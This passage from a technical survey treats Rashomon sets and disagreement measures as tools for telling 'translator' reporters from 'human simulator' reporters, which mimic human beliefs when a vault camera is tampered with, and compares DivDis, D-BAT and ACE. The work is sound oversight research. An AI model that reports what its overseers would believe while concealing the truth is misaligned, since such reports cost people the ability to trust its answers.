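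The amount of noise controls how many draws qualify. For ridge regression with standardised, uncorrelated features, the paper proves

$$\Pr(\text{draw is in the set})\ge 1-\frac{(1+\lambda)\,pM}{\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. If $M=1$, $p=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, and the penalty is small, at least about 95% of draws qualify. In the experiments, more than 70% of Gaussian draws met the tolerance of 0.004 that so few retrained networks had met.

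Dropout also produced models much faster. On six financial and medical data sets, with networks of 1,000 hidden neurons, it was 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. On the four data sets where the experimenters also ran weight perturbation, dropout was about 1,100 to 5,300 times as fast as weight perturbation.

That speed comes from adding noise without regard to direction. When Gaussian dropout with $\alpha=0.01$ is applied to the best two-feature probe, the average draw has a loss about 0.0025 above the minimum, which is the whole tolerance. But the probe's score on the hacked scene typically changes by only about 0.07, while the set allows a change of 1. Nearly all the extra loss comes from changing the sum of the weights, which makes the probe's predictions on ordinary scenes less accurate. Standard dropout does worse, because removing either weight halves the score on ordinary scenes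 and raises the loss by about 0.13, far beyond the tolerance.

### Searching across model classes

The methods so far stay within one class of model. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, extend the Rashomon set to several classes at once. The name comes from CASH, short for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, the task of choosing both a kind of model and the settings that control its training. For each class $m$ and setting $s$, let $f_{m,s}$ be the model that training produces. With $R$ for the expected loss and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the best model in any class, the CASHomon set is

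$$\{\,f_{m,s} : R(f_{m,s})\le R(f_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\,\}$$

The search is difficult because the cutoff depends on the best model, which is unknown at the start. TruVarImp, an algorithm by Ewald and colleagues, searches for the best model and the cutoff together. It first trains a few settings from each class, then fits a statistical model that predicts the loss of every untried setting, with a range of uncertainty. At each step, it trains the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about which setting is best and which ones are inside the cutoff. It classifies a setting as inside or outside once the setting's range of plausible losses no longer overlaps the range of plausible cutoffs.

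They tested it with up to 48,000 candidate settings, 8,000 for each class, and a tolerance of 5% of the best loss. On average, it identified members more accurately than random search, ordinary optimisation and several earlier algorithms. On a version of COMPAS, the set contained models from every class, including 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 single decision trees. On the breast cancer and car quality data, no single decision tree was accurate enough to be included. TreeFARMS would still have returned a full Rashomon set for those data, because it compares each tree with the best tree.

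The classes also relied on different features. In COMPAS, one feature about prior convictions had either almost no importance or almost the highest possible importance in most trees from TreeFARMS. In most models in the CASHomon set, it had between 25% and 60% of the importance of the model's top feature.

A CASHomon set is wider than an ordinary Rashomon set because it includes several model classes, but it is narrower within each class because it contains only the models that training produces from the available settings. In the two-feature example, changing the strength of the ridge penalty changes the size of the probe's weights but keeps them equal, so no setting yields a translator. A decision tree, however, needs only one of the two features and would use either the camera or the diamond.

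### How the methods compare

On the small data sets where *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* could run all the methods, weight perturbation found the most disagreement, followed by dropout and then retraining with new seeds. On two of the data sets, the retrained networks hardly disagreed, while dropout found many conflicts. Hsu and Calmon likewise found a wider spread of scores with weight perturbation than with 100 random seeds. But for very large networks, dropout can find less disagreement than retraining, because its models stay close to the one it started from. The dropout paper suggests retraining a few networks and then applying dropout to each.

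*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), by Jain, Wang and colleagues, uses a different test and finds a different order. They simulated a hospital that must choose which of 1,000 patients to enrol in a care programme. They collected models whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best, used each one to pick the patients most likely to have chronic illnesses, and counted the different groups of patients picked. The ranges cover two definitions of who qualified and programmes with room for a quarter or half of the patients.

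| How the models differ | Models within the tolerance | Different groups selected |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 999–1,000 | 26–68 |
| Shuffled data order | 835–959 | 62–184 |
| Different feature subsets | 1,386–1,674 | 373–734 |
| Bootstrapped training data | 997–1,000 | 997–1,000 |

Almost every bootstrapped model selected a different group, while 1,000 perturbed models produced at most 68 distinct groups, probably because each perturbation run pushes one patient's score and is not designed to reorder the others. The method can therefore show the widest range of scores for each patient and still produce models that are nearly the same overall. Some of the differences in the table have causes other than the sampling method. The feature subsets used simple scoring systems instead of neural networks, and the shuffled models were successive stages of training, so they shared much of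 their history.

The models in a large sample can also all miss the same cases. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model that Jain and colleagues found.

Frohnapfel and colleagues could check a sample of sparse trees against the full set, because TreeFARMS had listed them all. They produced the sample by training trees on bootstrapped data and varying settings such as depth. On COMPAS, 500 of these trees disagreed about 48.0% of the people, compared with 52.0% for the more than 2 million enumerated trees, so the sample revealed about 92% of the disputed cases. In further tests on employment data, varying only the seeds and settings revealed the fewest disputed cases. Leaving out one of 13 features did little better, while bootstrapping worked well.

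That is encouraging for estimating roughly how many inputs are in dispute, but less so for finding translators, because only unusual trees disagree with the rest on the missing 8%. If translators are unusual among accurate reporters, the sample could miss the inputs that expose imitation. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that finding no conflict about a person may only mean that the sample was too narrow.

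*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* also measured disagreement within its pools of 100 networks. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally disagreed more than networks that differed only in data order or dropout pattern, although varying the starting weights often left the fewest networks within the tolerance. On images, the source of randomness mattered less than the task. The networks disagreed on up to about half of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but typically on less than 20% of those in a set of clothing images.

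Models in a sample can disagree on many inputs without being of different kinds. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, trained networks to copy the answers of other networks, then drew 5,000 dropout versions of each copy at each of 10 noise levels. In a task about whether people had moved house, the versions at low noise levels disagreed among themselves on 40% to 100% of the cases, yet each version differed from the copy it came from on at most a tiny share of them.

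Scattered errors alone can make models disagree on many inputs. If each of 5,000 models changed a random 0.1% of the answers, at least one model would change the answer on more than 99% of inputs. A high count of disputed inputs is therefore a poor way to judge whether a sample contains both translators and simulators.

These rankings may not carry over to reporters. All the comparisons used ordinary classifiers and mostly tested them on inputs like their training data, where much of the disagreement comes from noise and limited data. That explains why bootstrapping does so well. But bootstrapping never separates two signals that match in every labelled scene, as the two-feature probe shows. Hiding features is the form of retraining that separates them in that example, even though it ranked below bootstrapping in both comparisons that included it.

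### Reporters built on a language model

Suppose the predictor is a language model, and the experimenter has 1,000 labelled scenes and 1,000 new ones. To enumerate the good reporters, the experimenter would have to turn the predictor's internal state into a short list of yes-or-no features and use small decision trees as reporters. The list of good trees would be complete only for the chosen features. If none of those features records whether the diamond is there, the class of trees contains no translator.

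For a linear probe, the ellipsoid makes sampling unnecessary. If the probe has 4,096 inputs, the Hessian has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. One formula then gives the full range of scores for each new scene. But 1,000 labelled scenes can constrain at most 1,000 of the 4,096 directions in which the weights can move. In the other directions, of which there are at least 3,096, only the penalty limits the weights. Many new scenes will differ from the training scenes in some of those directions, so for most of them the set may contain probes that give opposite answers, whether or not anyone has tampered with the camera. A wide range shows that a scene is unfamiliar, which can be the case even when a human would describe the scene correctly.

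Fine-tuning a large model 100 times takes far more compute than retraining a small head 100 times. When the fine-tuning runs share their pre-trained weights, the seed mainly changes the order of the data, the dropout pattern and the starting weights of any added layer. In the tabular experiments, data order and dropout patterns produced the least disagreement. If the same holds for language models, 100 fine-tuned reporters could all be slightly different versions of one human simulator. Starting from separately pre-trained models would give more variety, but each model would have a different internal state, and the reporters may disagree because the predictors they read disagree.

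Weight perturbation would take 2,000 runs, one for each answer to each new scene. That is feasible for a head, but with a fully fine-tuned model every run would be a short training job with repeated checks on the labelled scenes. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a large network can probably change its answer to one scene without changing anything else, so the method may find both answers for almost every scene. A reporter that has learned an exception for one scene may be neither a translator nor a simulator. Isolated exceptions do less to reduce a loss that rewards disagreement across many scenes at once.

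Dropout could produce thousands of reporters from a single fine-tuned model in the time it takes to run them. Baltz and colleagues applied it to language models that classify the sentiment of a text. The main weakness of dropout is that it depends on the starting reporter. If that reporter is a human simulator, small random changes are unlikely to produce the calculations a translator needs, so the sample would mostly show where the simulator's own answer is uncertain. Applying dropout to several separately trained reporters would widen the search, though the sample could still contain no translator.

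A search across classes could include linear probes, heads of several sizes and fine-tuned models, each reading different layers of the predictor. These reporters would have different inductive biases, so they would be more likely than copies of one design to split into translators and simulators. TruVarImp could reduce the number of training runs needed to find settings that produce accurate reporters. But it only predicts whether an untried setting would qualify, and the experimenter would still have to train a reporter with that setting to see its answers.

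If a fine-tuned model reproduces the labellers' consistent mistakes, its low loss tightens the shared cutoff for every class. An honest probe might then fail, even though it would have passed in a comparison with other probes. Setting a separate cutoff for each class would keep the probe, but the reporters being compared would no longer be equally accurate.

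## Measuring disagreement on new inputs

After collecting a sample of accurate reporters, the experimenter runs them all on new scenes and measures how often they disagree. Two standard measures of disagreement can give results that differ by a factor of two or more on the same answers.

### Four measures

Suppose a reference reporter answers "yes" to ten new scenes, and three alternatives each change some of those answers.

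| Reporter | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Scenes 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* defines two measures for this kind of comparison. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one member of the set contradicts the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single member contradicts it. With $f_0$ for the reference and $R$ for the set,

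$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{f\in R}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{f\in R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]$$

In the example, between them the alternatives change the answers on scenes 1 to 4, so ambiguity is 4/10. No single alternative changes more than two answers, so discrepancy is 2/10. If A were the reference, ambiguity would still be 4/10, because an input is disputed whenever the members do not all agree. Discrepancy would rise to 3/10, because A and C differ on scenes 1, 2 and 4.

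The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs, and it needs no reference. The six pairs in the table differ on 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3 scenes, an average of about 22%.

The gap between ambiguity and discrepancy can be large in real data. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, one model within 1% of the best accuracy changed the predictions for 17% of people, but 44% of people had their prediction changed by at least one such model.

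This example applies the measures to three hypothetical samples of 100 reporters, using 1,000 new scenes with a mix rate of 5%. In the first two samples, the reporters' only errors come from imitation. In the third, every reporter is a human simulator that also gives the wrong imitation on 10 randomly chosen scenes.

| Sample | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 simulators, 1 translator | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
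| 50 simulators, 50 translators | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100 simulators with random errors | 63% | 2% | 2% |

Ambiguity is by far the highest in the sample with no translator. The pairwise rate barely changes when a sample contains a single translator, because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include it. Discrepancy is the best of the three at detecting a lone translator, but a reporter with unrelated errors on 5% of the scenes would produce the same figure. A low discrepancy is easier to interpret. If a sample contains an exact translator and an exact simulator, the two must disagree at the mix rate, so if no pair disagrees that often, at least one of them is missing. This test requires knowing the mix rate, which the experimenter rarely does.

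All three measures treat answers as a plain yes or no, although most reporters give probabilities. Hsu and Calmon point out that two models with scores of 49% and 51% then count as being in full conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) avoids this by counting only changes of at least some chosen size, δ. Hsu and Calmon instead measure how far apart the scores for a single input are, using what they call Rashomon capacity:

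$$m_C(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\sup_{P}\,\inf_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here $P$ gives a weight to each member of the set, and $q$ is a compromise prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures in bits how far a member's probabilities are from the compromise. For each choice of weights, $q$ is chosen to minimize the average divergence. The weights are then chosen to make this minimum as large as possible.

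Capacity is 1 if every member gives the same probabilities. It reaches the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some member gives it a probability of 1. For a yes-or-no question, scores of 49% and 51% give a capacity of about 1.0002, scores of 10% and 90% give 1.44, and scores of 1% and 99% give 1.89. Hsu and Calmon warn that the values can look small even when the scores differ a lot. Only the highest and lowest scores matter for a yes-or-no question, so a single confident translator among 99 confident simulators gives the same capacity as an even split between the two.

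### Comparison with held-out inputs

Some of the disagreement on new scenes would also occur on familiar ones, because training leaves every reporter with slightly different errors. The experimenter should therefore run the same reporters on held-out scenes from the training distribution and measure how much more they disagree on the new scenes. Scenes used in training make a poor baseline, because reporters that had memorised the labels would disagree too little on them, making the increase look too large.

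Accuracy limits how high the held-out rate can be. Two models can give different yes-or-no answers only where one of them is wrong, so *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* proves that on labelled data

$$\text{discrepancy}\le 2\hat L(f_0)+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat L(f_0)$ is the reference model's error rate. If the reference makes 1% errors and the tolerance is 2%, no member can contradict it on more than 4% of the inputs. The same reasoning on new scenes would require the error rates there, which nobody knows. Low disagreement on held-out scenes mostly follows from having selected accurate reporters, and it sets no limit on how often they disagree elsewhere.

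The comparison is more precise with more scenes. Suppose two reporters disagree on 2% of held-out scenes and 6% of new ones. With 200 scenes of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the increase is about 3.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the increase. With 1,000 of each, it is about 1.7 points. Detecting rare tampering requires even larger samples. If the translator and the simulator give different answers on only one in 200 new scenes, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no such scene.

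Of these measures, ambiguity depends most on the number of reporters. In the sample with random errors, using 10 reporters instead of 100 would lower ambiguity from 63% to about 10%, while the pairwise rate would stay at 2%. An ambiguity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of models used to compute it. A few well-chosen models can sometimes replace many. On COMPAS, Hsu and Calmon found 10 models that reproduced most of the spread in scores among 163, but they had to train all 163 before choosing the 10.

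A wider tolerance can raise ambiguity and discrepancy but never lower them. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing the tolerance on the statistical uncertainty in the loss, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. If the labels contain learnable errors, a larger test set could therefore narrow the tolerance enough to exclude the translator.

We can also calculate the results for every tolerance at once. For each input, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* searches for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the reference classifier on that input. The extra loss of that classifier is the tolerance at which the input becomes disputed. For the two-signal probe whose good weights form an ellipsoid, the hacked scene is disputed at any positive tolerance, while the ordinary scene becomes disputed only at a tolerance of about 0.5, which is about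 200 times the value used in that example.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Disagreement usually grows when the inputs change, and for neural networks the growth can follow a regular pattern. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 benchmarks. For each pair they measured agreement, the share of inputs on which the two networks give the same answer, on both familiar and shifted data. On many benchmarks, the pairs fell close to a straight line:

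$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on shifted data})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on familiar data})+b$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. On satellite images from a shifted distribution, $a$ was 0.954 and $b$ was −0.121. A pair of models that agreed on 90% of the familiar images would agree on about 86% of the shifted ones.

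The accuracies of the individual networks followed a line with almost the same slope and intercept as the line for agreement. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so Baek and colleagues could fit the line to unlabelled data and use it to estimate accuracy. On most data sets where the pattern held, their estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. Where it failed, on tumour images from another hospital and photographs from wildlife cameras, the average error was about 5 points. The slopes and intercepts matched only for neural networks, not for simpler models such as logistic regression or random forests.

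Later evidence supports using agreement to rank models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested it on two shifts where the models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy, which breaks an assumption behind earlier theory. Agreement still ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.979 on microscope images of cells and 0.926 on artistic renderings of everyday objects.

The theoretical support is narrower. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training fits only the output layer. It proves an exact straight line for disagreement when the network has more hidden units than training examples and no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the line is only approximate. The line disappears if there are fewer hidden units than examples, or if the two networks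 being compared share their random first layer and differ only in their training data. Reporters that read the same frozen predictor but train on different samples of scenes resemble that last case, though the theorem does not cover them.

Even where disagreement follows a straight line, the line's intercept can differ from that of the line for error, which would make an accuracy estimate wrong. In experiments on tumour images and small photographs, Lee and colleagues found a straight line for disagreement but no clear line for error. They attribute this to a change in how the labels relate to the inputs, which disagreement cannot reflect because it is calculated without labels.

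That is a serious limit for reporters. Suppose all the sampled reporters are exact simulators, and tampering that no viewer can detect appears in 5% of the new scenes. The reporters agree on those scenes as much as on any others, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy, but their accuracy about what happened to the diamond falls by 5 points.

### Stability under small shifts

Hsu and colleagues prove that a model near the best on one distribution stays near the best on a similar one. Let $D$ be the original distribution and $D'$ the new one, and suppose the correct label for any given input stays the same. For a loss between 0 and 1, if

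$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,D')\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

then every model within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best on $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on $D'$. The condition keeps any model's average loss from changing by more than $\varepsilon/4$, so the gap between a model and the best one can grow by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

With a tolerance of 2%, the divergence between the old and new distributions can be at most 0.00005. If the new distribution is the old one plus a share $m$ of scenes unlike any in training, the divergence is $-\ln(1-m)$, or roughly $m$. The guarantee therefore holds only if at most one scene in 20,000 is unfamiliar.

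A companion theorem covers two data sets of $n$ examples that differ in at most $K$ examples. Every model in the Rashomon set for one data set is also in the set for the other if the tolerance is raised by $2K/n$. Replacing 20 of 1,000 scenes would therefore require raising the tolerance by 4 percentage points. In tests on four data sets with the tolerance raised by $2K/n$, the old and new Rashomon sets were nearly identical when 2% of the examples changed and still overlapped heavily when 6% changed.

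Both theorems concern only average loss, so the translator and the simulator may both stay in the set after a small shift in the data and still contradict each other on every unfamiliar scene. In practice, an experimenter does not need to train a new sample of reporters after each minor change.

### Identical policies that diverge

An experiment with a simulated taxi shows that agreement in training can guarantee little. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy an optimal driver that had to complete five passenger trips before running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random seed. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach and calculates the exact probability of each outcome. They found that 82 of the policies behaved identically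 and always completed the five trips, although many of them gave different importance to inputs such as fuel and position.

Gross and colleagues took five of these policies and raised the number of jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
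| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At five jobs the disagreement is zero, with no sampling error, but at seven jobs the success rates range from 0% to 100%. At nine and ten jobs every policy fails, so the rates match again, but the policies still act differently. When the model checker could choose, in each situation, any action that at least one of the five policies would take, it found a way to complete all ten jobs every time, which no single policy or majority vote did.

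The model checker could pick out those actions because it had an exact model of the taxi's world, which an experimenter with disputed answers about a SmartVault lacks. The taxi policies also failed to different degrees as the task got longer, whereas translators and simulators would split into two kinds.

### Scores for single inputs

Flagging imitation requires a score for each scene. If the reporters dispute 50 of 1,000 new scenes, the overall rate of 5% does not identify which 50 a person should investigate. In their review, Ganesh and colleagues list ambiguity and discrepancy as measures of a whole data set, and Rashomon capacity as a measure of an individual input. The tolerance at which an input becomes disputed can also serve as an individual score. A lower tolerance means that the labelled data constrain the answer less.

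Scores based on averages can hide a small group of translators. Suppose 95 simulators give a 99% probability that the diamond is safe, and 5 translators give 1%. The average is 94%, which looks like a fairly confident "yes". But the capacity is 1.89 out of a possible 2, which indicates strong disagreement. The average is also 50% both when half the reporters are certain of each answer and when all of them are unsure, so it can't distinguish these cases.

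Capacity has the opposite weakness, because one faulty reporter is enough to produce a high score. In the sample of simulators with random errors, it would flag about 630 of the 1,000 scenes if the reporters were confident in their mistakes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* notes that if a system withholds its answer on every disputed input, ambiguity is the share of answers withheld. In this sample, that system would withhold 63% of its answers without exposing any imitation.

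*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* describes a score that combines how clearly a group of models favours one answer with how much each model's prediction varies when the experimenters slightly alter its internal representation of the input. The system sends inputs with low scores to a human expert. Using several models let far fewer errors through than checking a single model in this way, and sent only moderately more cases to the experts.

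That design suits unstable predictions. The 95 simulators would probably pass it, since they favour one answer by a wide margin and may all keep giving it under small changes. The paper cautions that models can agree and still be wrong. It also assumes that the expert labels the case correctly, but that assumption fails if the camera is hacked and the expert sees only the footage.

### Predicting disagreement from one model

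Running 100 reporters on every new scene takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict from one model where the others will differ. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with large pre-trained image models in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*. For each picture, they used one model's internal representation to find the 50 most similar pictures in a reference collection, then did the same with the other models. They measured agreement as the average overlap between these lists, and trained a small network to predict that overlap from the first model's representation alone.

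On new pictures from the same collection, predicted and measured agreement correlated at 0.71 to 0.75, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. On nine other data sets, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. Under heavy visual noise, the correlation fell to 0.39, or about 15% of the variation. Ma and colleagues also used one model to predict agreement among three others, excluding its own list from the comparison, and obtained a correlation of 0.58. These results support the claim that models tend to disagree on some pictures, and that a single model's representation contains part of the evidence about which ones.

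The link to wrong answers is much weaker. Across the nine data sets, predicted disagreement had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the error of a classifier built on the first model. Ignoring ties, the picture with the higher predicted disagreement in a pair also has the higher error about 60% of the time. The models also differed in training data and objectives, so they were not a Rashomon set for one task. The study compared their representations instead of their answers to a question.

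Such a predictor could help choose which new scenes to run through the full sample of reporters. But it has to learn from scenes where the experimenter has already measured disagreement. If those scenes come only from the training distribution, translators and simulators agree on all of them, so the predictor has no examples of the disagreement it is supposed to find.

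## Training reporters to disagree

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits the labels, a tendency called simplicity bias. If imitation is simpler than translation, retraining with new random seeds may therefore produce only human simulators.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate* using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds. They removed every training picture of a water bird on land or a land bird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. An ordinary ensemble of two networks then scored 34.8% on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, worse than guessing. Using a few test labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. When they instead trained the two networks to disagree on unlabelled pictures and picked the better one in the same way, it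 scored 82.4%.

Methods of this kind add a term to the training loss. For two reporters $f_1$ and $f_2$, the total is

$$\hat L(f_1)+\hat L(f_2)+\alpha\,A(f_1,f_2)$$

where $\hat L$ is the usual loss on the labelled scenes, $A$ penalises the wrong relationship between their answers on the new scenes, and $\alpha$ sets how much that penalty counts. The methods differ mainly in $A$.

### Three losses

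DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, gives one network several heads and trains them together. Its penalty is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the new inputs:

$$A_{\text{DivDis}}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of new inputs on which one head answers $a$ and the other answers $b$, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the shares for each head alone. The penalty is zero when the heads are statistically independent, meaning that one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues aimed for independence rather than contradiction because a head and its exact opposite rely on the same features. A head that gives the same answer to every input is also independent of the rest, so an optional term keeps how often each head gives each answer near a value the experimenter chooses.

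Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, published a similar method at about the same time. Their method, D-BAT, pushes for contradiction on every new input. It trains one model normally, freezes it, and trains another to fit the labels while reducing the average of

$$A_{\text{D-BAT}}=-\log\big(p_1(\text{yes})\,p_2(\text{no})+p_1(\text{no})\,p_2(\text{yes})\big)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The reasoning is that the correct function could be any that fits the training data, so the new model should be as far as possible from the one already found. The paper proves that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both match the label in training. If the frozen model uses only colour, and the new inputs combine colours and shapes in other ways, the model with the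 lowest loss uses only shape.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for disagreement on only some of the new inputs. With two heads, ACE works as follows:

1. For each new input, calculate the probability that one head answers "yes" and the other "no", and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the $k$ inputs with the highest probabilities of disagreement.
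3. Treat those opposite answers as labels and train the heads towards them.
4. Leave the other new inputs alone, and repeat with the next batch.

If $a_i$ is the answer chosen for one head on input $i$, and $\bar a_i$ is the opposite answer, the penalty is

$$A_{\text{ACE}}=\frac1k\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k}\big[-\log p_1(a_i\mid x_i)-\log p_2(\bar a_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

The experimenter sets $k$ by assuming a minimum mix rate. With 1,000 new inputs and an assumed minimum of 10%, $k$ is 100. Training starts with a minimum of zero and raises it gradually, so the heads first separate where they already differ most.

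### The losses on ten scenes

Suppose an experimenter has a human simulator and ten new scenes. The camera shows a diamond in eight scenes and an empty pedestal in two. In two of the eight, a hidden theft has removed the diamond, so the mix rate is 20%. Four candidates for a second reporter all fit every training scene:

- A copy of the simulator.
- A direct translator, which contradicts the simulator on the two hidden thefts.
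- An alarm reader, which answers from an alarm that matched the labels in training but is unrelated to the diamond in the new scenes. It contradicts the simulator on four of the eight scenes with a visible diamond and one of the two without.
- A contrarian, which detects that a plan is unfamiliar and then reverses the simulator's answer.

The table gives the penalty for pairing each candidate with the simulator, assuming every reporter is 99% confident in its answers. The figures use natural logarithms, and the DivDis column omits the optional extra term.

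| Second reporter | Scenes in dispute | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, $k=2$ | ACE, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0.42 | 3.92 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Translator | 2 | 0.19 | 3.14 | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| Alarm reader | 5 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Contrarian | 10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DivDis favours the alarm reader, and D-BAT favours the contrarian. ACE with $k=2$ gives its lowest penalty to the translator, but also to the alarm reader and the contrarian. With $k=5$, ACE penalises the translator for agreeing with the simulator on three scenes where both are right.

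The ACE columns show results for a version that pools both directions of disagreement. The default version requires the same number of disagreements in each direction, which does not suit the vault example because hidden thefts make the simulator output "yes" and the translator output "no", and nothing in the example causes the reverse.

### The mix rate and proper scoring

For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ that coincide in training, the mix rate is

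$$r=\Pr_{\text{new}}\big[C_1(x)\neq C_2(x)\big]$$

With more than two concepts, the disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which the concepts do not all agree. Daniels and colleagues use this rate to state when each penalty is a proper score, meaning that a pair of heads matching the two true concepts gets the lowest possible penalty.

- D-BAT is proper only if $r=1$. Its penalty reaches zero only when the heads contradict each other on every new input.
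- DivDis is proper only if the two concepts are independent on the new inputs. This requires $r=P(C_1{=}\text{no})P(C_2{=}\text{yes})+P(C_1{=}\text{yes})P(C_2{=}\text{no})$, which is 50% when each concept is "yes" half the time.
- ACE is proper if the assumed minimum for each direction of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. The heads then have enough real disagreements to fill the top $k$.

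The simulator answers "yes" in 80% of the ten scenes and the translator in 60%, so DivDis would need a mix rate of 44%. Changing the number of thefts may not help. If the reporters differ only because tampering hides thefts, the diamond is never present when the camera shows an empty pedestal. Their answers can then be independent only if one reporter gives the same answer in every new scene, and in that case DivDis can also give a copy of that constant answer a penalty of zero.

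A proper score may still not identify the right pair, because wrong pairs may score equally well. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training with no disagreement term is also proper in this sense. ACE relies on the training process to break the ties. Confident answers push the boundary between "yes" and "no" into gaps between clusters of inputs, and Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts follow such gaps. For this to work with a reporter, the predictor's internal state would have to separate scenes with a diamond from scenes without one more cleanly than it separates familiar plans from unfamiliar ones. Otherwise the contrarian may be easier to learn than the translator.

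Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for D-BAT. The new model can satisfy the loss by learning to tell training inputs from new ones, if that is easier than learning a different feature.

### Results on images and text

The early experiments used training sets in which two features matched perfectly. In one by Pagliardini and colleagues, each handwritten digit always had its own colour. An ordinary network learned the colours and scored 12.3% on test images with random colours, where guessing gives 10%. The better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. In another task, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit no longer matched the vehicle, an ordinary network scored 50.0% on recognising the vehicle and D-BAT scored 73.3%. D-BAT's score fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other objects.

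Results on less artificial data varied. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, but on photographs of everyday objects a single D-BAT model scored 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training.

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six tasks, each with two concepts that matched perfectly in training. The tasks were points on a grid, two kinds of joined pictures, Waterbirds, faces in which hair colour matched gender, and pairs of sentences in which only the contradictory pairs contained negation words. They put two heads on a pretrained image or text network for every task except the grid, although D-BAT needed a separate network for each model. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%, ran each configuration with three seeds, and tested ACE with assumed minimum mix rates of 10% and 50%. After training, they used test labels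 to match the heads to the concepts and measured the average gain in accuracy over ordinary training.

At a true mix rate of 10%, the 10% version of ACE did best, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. The 50% version did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but it did poorly below 50%, the minimum it assumes. DivDis worked best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts.

D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. The method requires the frozen model to have learned only one of the two concepts. Daniels and colleagues suggest that when neither concept is much simpler than the other, the frozen model uses a mixture of both, and contradicting a mixture doesn't isolate either concept.

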